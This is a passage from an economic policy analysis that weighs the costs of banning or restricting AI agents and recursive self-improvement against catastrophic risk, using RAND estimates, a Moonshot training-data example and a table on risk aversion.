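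Casar has since called for a narrower law. In November, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement). He later called a "skinny bill" on RSI an important priority for the next Congress and thought it might attract Republican support. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill, which uses the term once without defining it.

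If Casar's law prohibited only the use of AI to run research on its successors, it would resemble the ban on software research in the first table. Banks could keep their agents, human researchers could continue to improve AI, and AI could still work on chips and medicines. If the law copied the capability test from the broader bill, it would reduce growth almost as much as that bill would. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether chip design counts as AI research. Covering chip design would remove a much larger feedback loop in the model of Davidson and colleagues, but it would also reduce growth far more.

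All these estimates assume that everyone follows the same rule. RAND's model has only one economy, so it cannot show whether a country without agents would fall permanently behind or catch up by importing technology. If two countries started with economies of the same size and grew at RAND's median rates, the one with agents would have an economy about 65 percent larger after 20 years.† A ban in one country would do less to reduce the danger if development continued elsewhere. The Sanders bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements, but their success would depend on other governments.

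### Restraint by the companies

Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Such a policy would restrict deployment but not research, which is almost the opposite of Casar's proposal. The companies could keep using their strongest models to develop better ones while the rest of the economy used older models.

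The cost to the economy would depend on how far the public models fell behind. If businesses got each new capability a year late, GDP in 2030 would be about 12 percent lower in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, 3 percent lower in their substantial one and less than half a percent lower in their modest one.† The delay could shrink if secret models made research much faster and the company later released the results. But the policy would not limit the capability that concerns Ord most, AI that does research on its own successors. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Sanders bill would limit that capability, since its ban applies to internal as well as external deployment.

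Developers can also remove a specific skill. The Chinese company Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). In December, the model still led all other models with downloadable weights on a broad index of AI progress, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

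Moonshot therefore gave up some dangerous capability without losing its lead. This suggests that the restriction did little other harm to performance, though the unrestricted version might have scored higher on the index too. The gain in safety was also limited. The model failed the hacking test twice as often as it would have otherwise, but its predecessor had scored only 33 percent. General programming skill probably made up for much of the missing material. Because the weights are public, other people can also train the model on that material.

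The case is encouraging for rules against capabilities that few customers need, but less so for removing the ability to do AI research, because that ability consists largely of the programming and analysis that customers pay for.

### How large a risk would justify the cost

RAND estimated how much extra output a society would need in return for giving up agents. It compared the total value of output from 2025 to 2045 with and without agents, discounting future output by 8 percent a year, so that a dollar in 2045 counts for about 21 cents today. Output without agents would have to be 10 to 23 percent larger for a society to consider the two equally good, depending on how much the society dislikes uncertainty. That increase is worth 1.2 to 2.8 times US GDP in 2025.

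The most cautious society needs the least compensation for the restriction, because it gives little weight to the few simulations in which agents make people enormously rich, which account for much of the average gain. None of the simulations includes a catastrophe, so the calculation covers only caution about how fast the economy grows. The compensation would have to come from safety, stability or a fairer distribution of income.

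RAND calls the required compensation relatively modest. To compare it with the risk of human extinction, one can use the value of about $13 million that the US Department of Transportation puts on saving a life. At that price, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth about $4,400 trillion. RAND's range is equivalent to roughly $32 trillion to $75 trillion. Forgoing agents would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by between 0.7 and 1.7 percentage points.†

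RAND's estimate rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP if the difference in growth continues after 2045. A ban would then have to reduce the risk by about 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points to be justified.† Many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10 percent. If they are right, a ban that halved that risk would meet even the highest threshold. A ban that only moved development to another country would be much harder to justify.

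Better tools would lower the threshold further. By RAND's method, the economy with tools would need no compensation if tools raised output by 23 percent throughout the period and agents did not also gain from them. Tools that helped every worker could provide much of that increase.

A pause costs less than a permanent ban, but even short delays are expensive by RAND's estimates. RAND estimates that starting rapid growth in the number of agents one year earlier would be worth 60 percent of GDP, or about 5 percent per month. At that rate, a two-year delay would cost as much as the lowest estimate of the compensation for giving up agents until 2045. The one-year figure is very uncertain, ranging from 20 to 380 percent of GDP in 90 percent of the simulations.

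RAND's method also overstates the cost of a pause. It moves all of the economy's later growth forward by a year, including growth that would have happened without agents. The same formula gives a value of about 20 percent of GDP for an economy growing at an ordinary 2 percent a year.† Subtracting this would reduce the cost of a month's delay from 5 percent of GDP to a little over 3 percent. A pause can also have economic value if people use the time to learn. RAND cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), who find that adopting a potentially disastrous technology gradually can be the best policy because it lets society discover the risks before depending on the technology.

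### Why richer people should take fewer risks

Jones considered the same choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As RAND summarises his argument, growth stays moderate and manageable while people remain a bottleneck in research, but once AI can multiply its own research effort, both explosive growth and the loss of human control become real possibilities.

How much danger is worth accepting depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. An extra $10,000 matters much more to someone who earns $20,000 a year than to someone who earns $2 million. Economists represent this with γ (gamma), the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When a person's income doubles, the value of one more dollar is divided by 2^γ. It falls to a half if γ is one, a quarter if γ is two, and an eighth if γ is three.

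The table shows the highest risk of death worth taking for a given increase in income. At $13 million per life and about 40 remaining years, a year of life is worth roughly five times what an average American spends in a year, and the calculation uses that ratio.

| γ | Doubling today's income | Ten times today's income | Unlimited income | From double to ten times today's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
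| 1 | 12 percent† | 32 percent† | any risk short of certain death† | 22 percent† |
| 2 | 9 percent† | 15 percent† | 17 percent† | 7 percent† |
| 3 | 7 percent† | 9 percent† | 9 percent† | 2 percent† |

With γ at one, people would accept almost a one-in-three chance of dying to become ten times as rich. With γ at two or three, they would accept little more risk for unlimited wealth than for a tenfold increase, because more money is almost useless to someone already ten times as rich. An economic singularity would then be worth hardly more to them than very fast growth that eventually stopped.

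The last column is the most relevant to partial restraint. If safer tools had already doubled people's incomes, the step to ten times today's income would justify a risk of only 7 percent with γ at two, compared with 15 percent for someone starting from today's income. The case for accepting the risk from agents therefore gets weaker the more that tools can raise incomes.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk, because extra years do not lose their value as people get richer. If the tenfold income came with ten more years of healthy life for everyone, the acceptable risk with γ at two would rise from 15 to 32 percent.† A restriction that delayed cures would therefore be much harder to justify than one that only delayed higher incomes. But these figures count only people alive today. Including future generations, who would never exist after an extinction, would lower the acceptable risk at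 every level of income.
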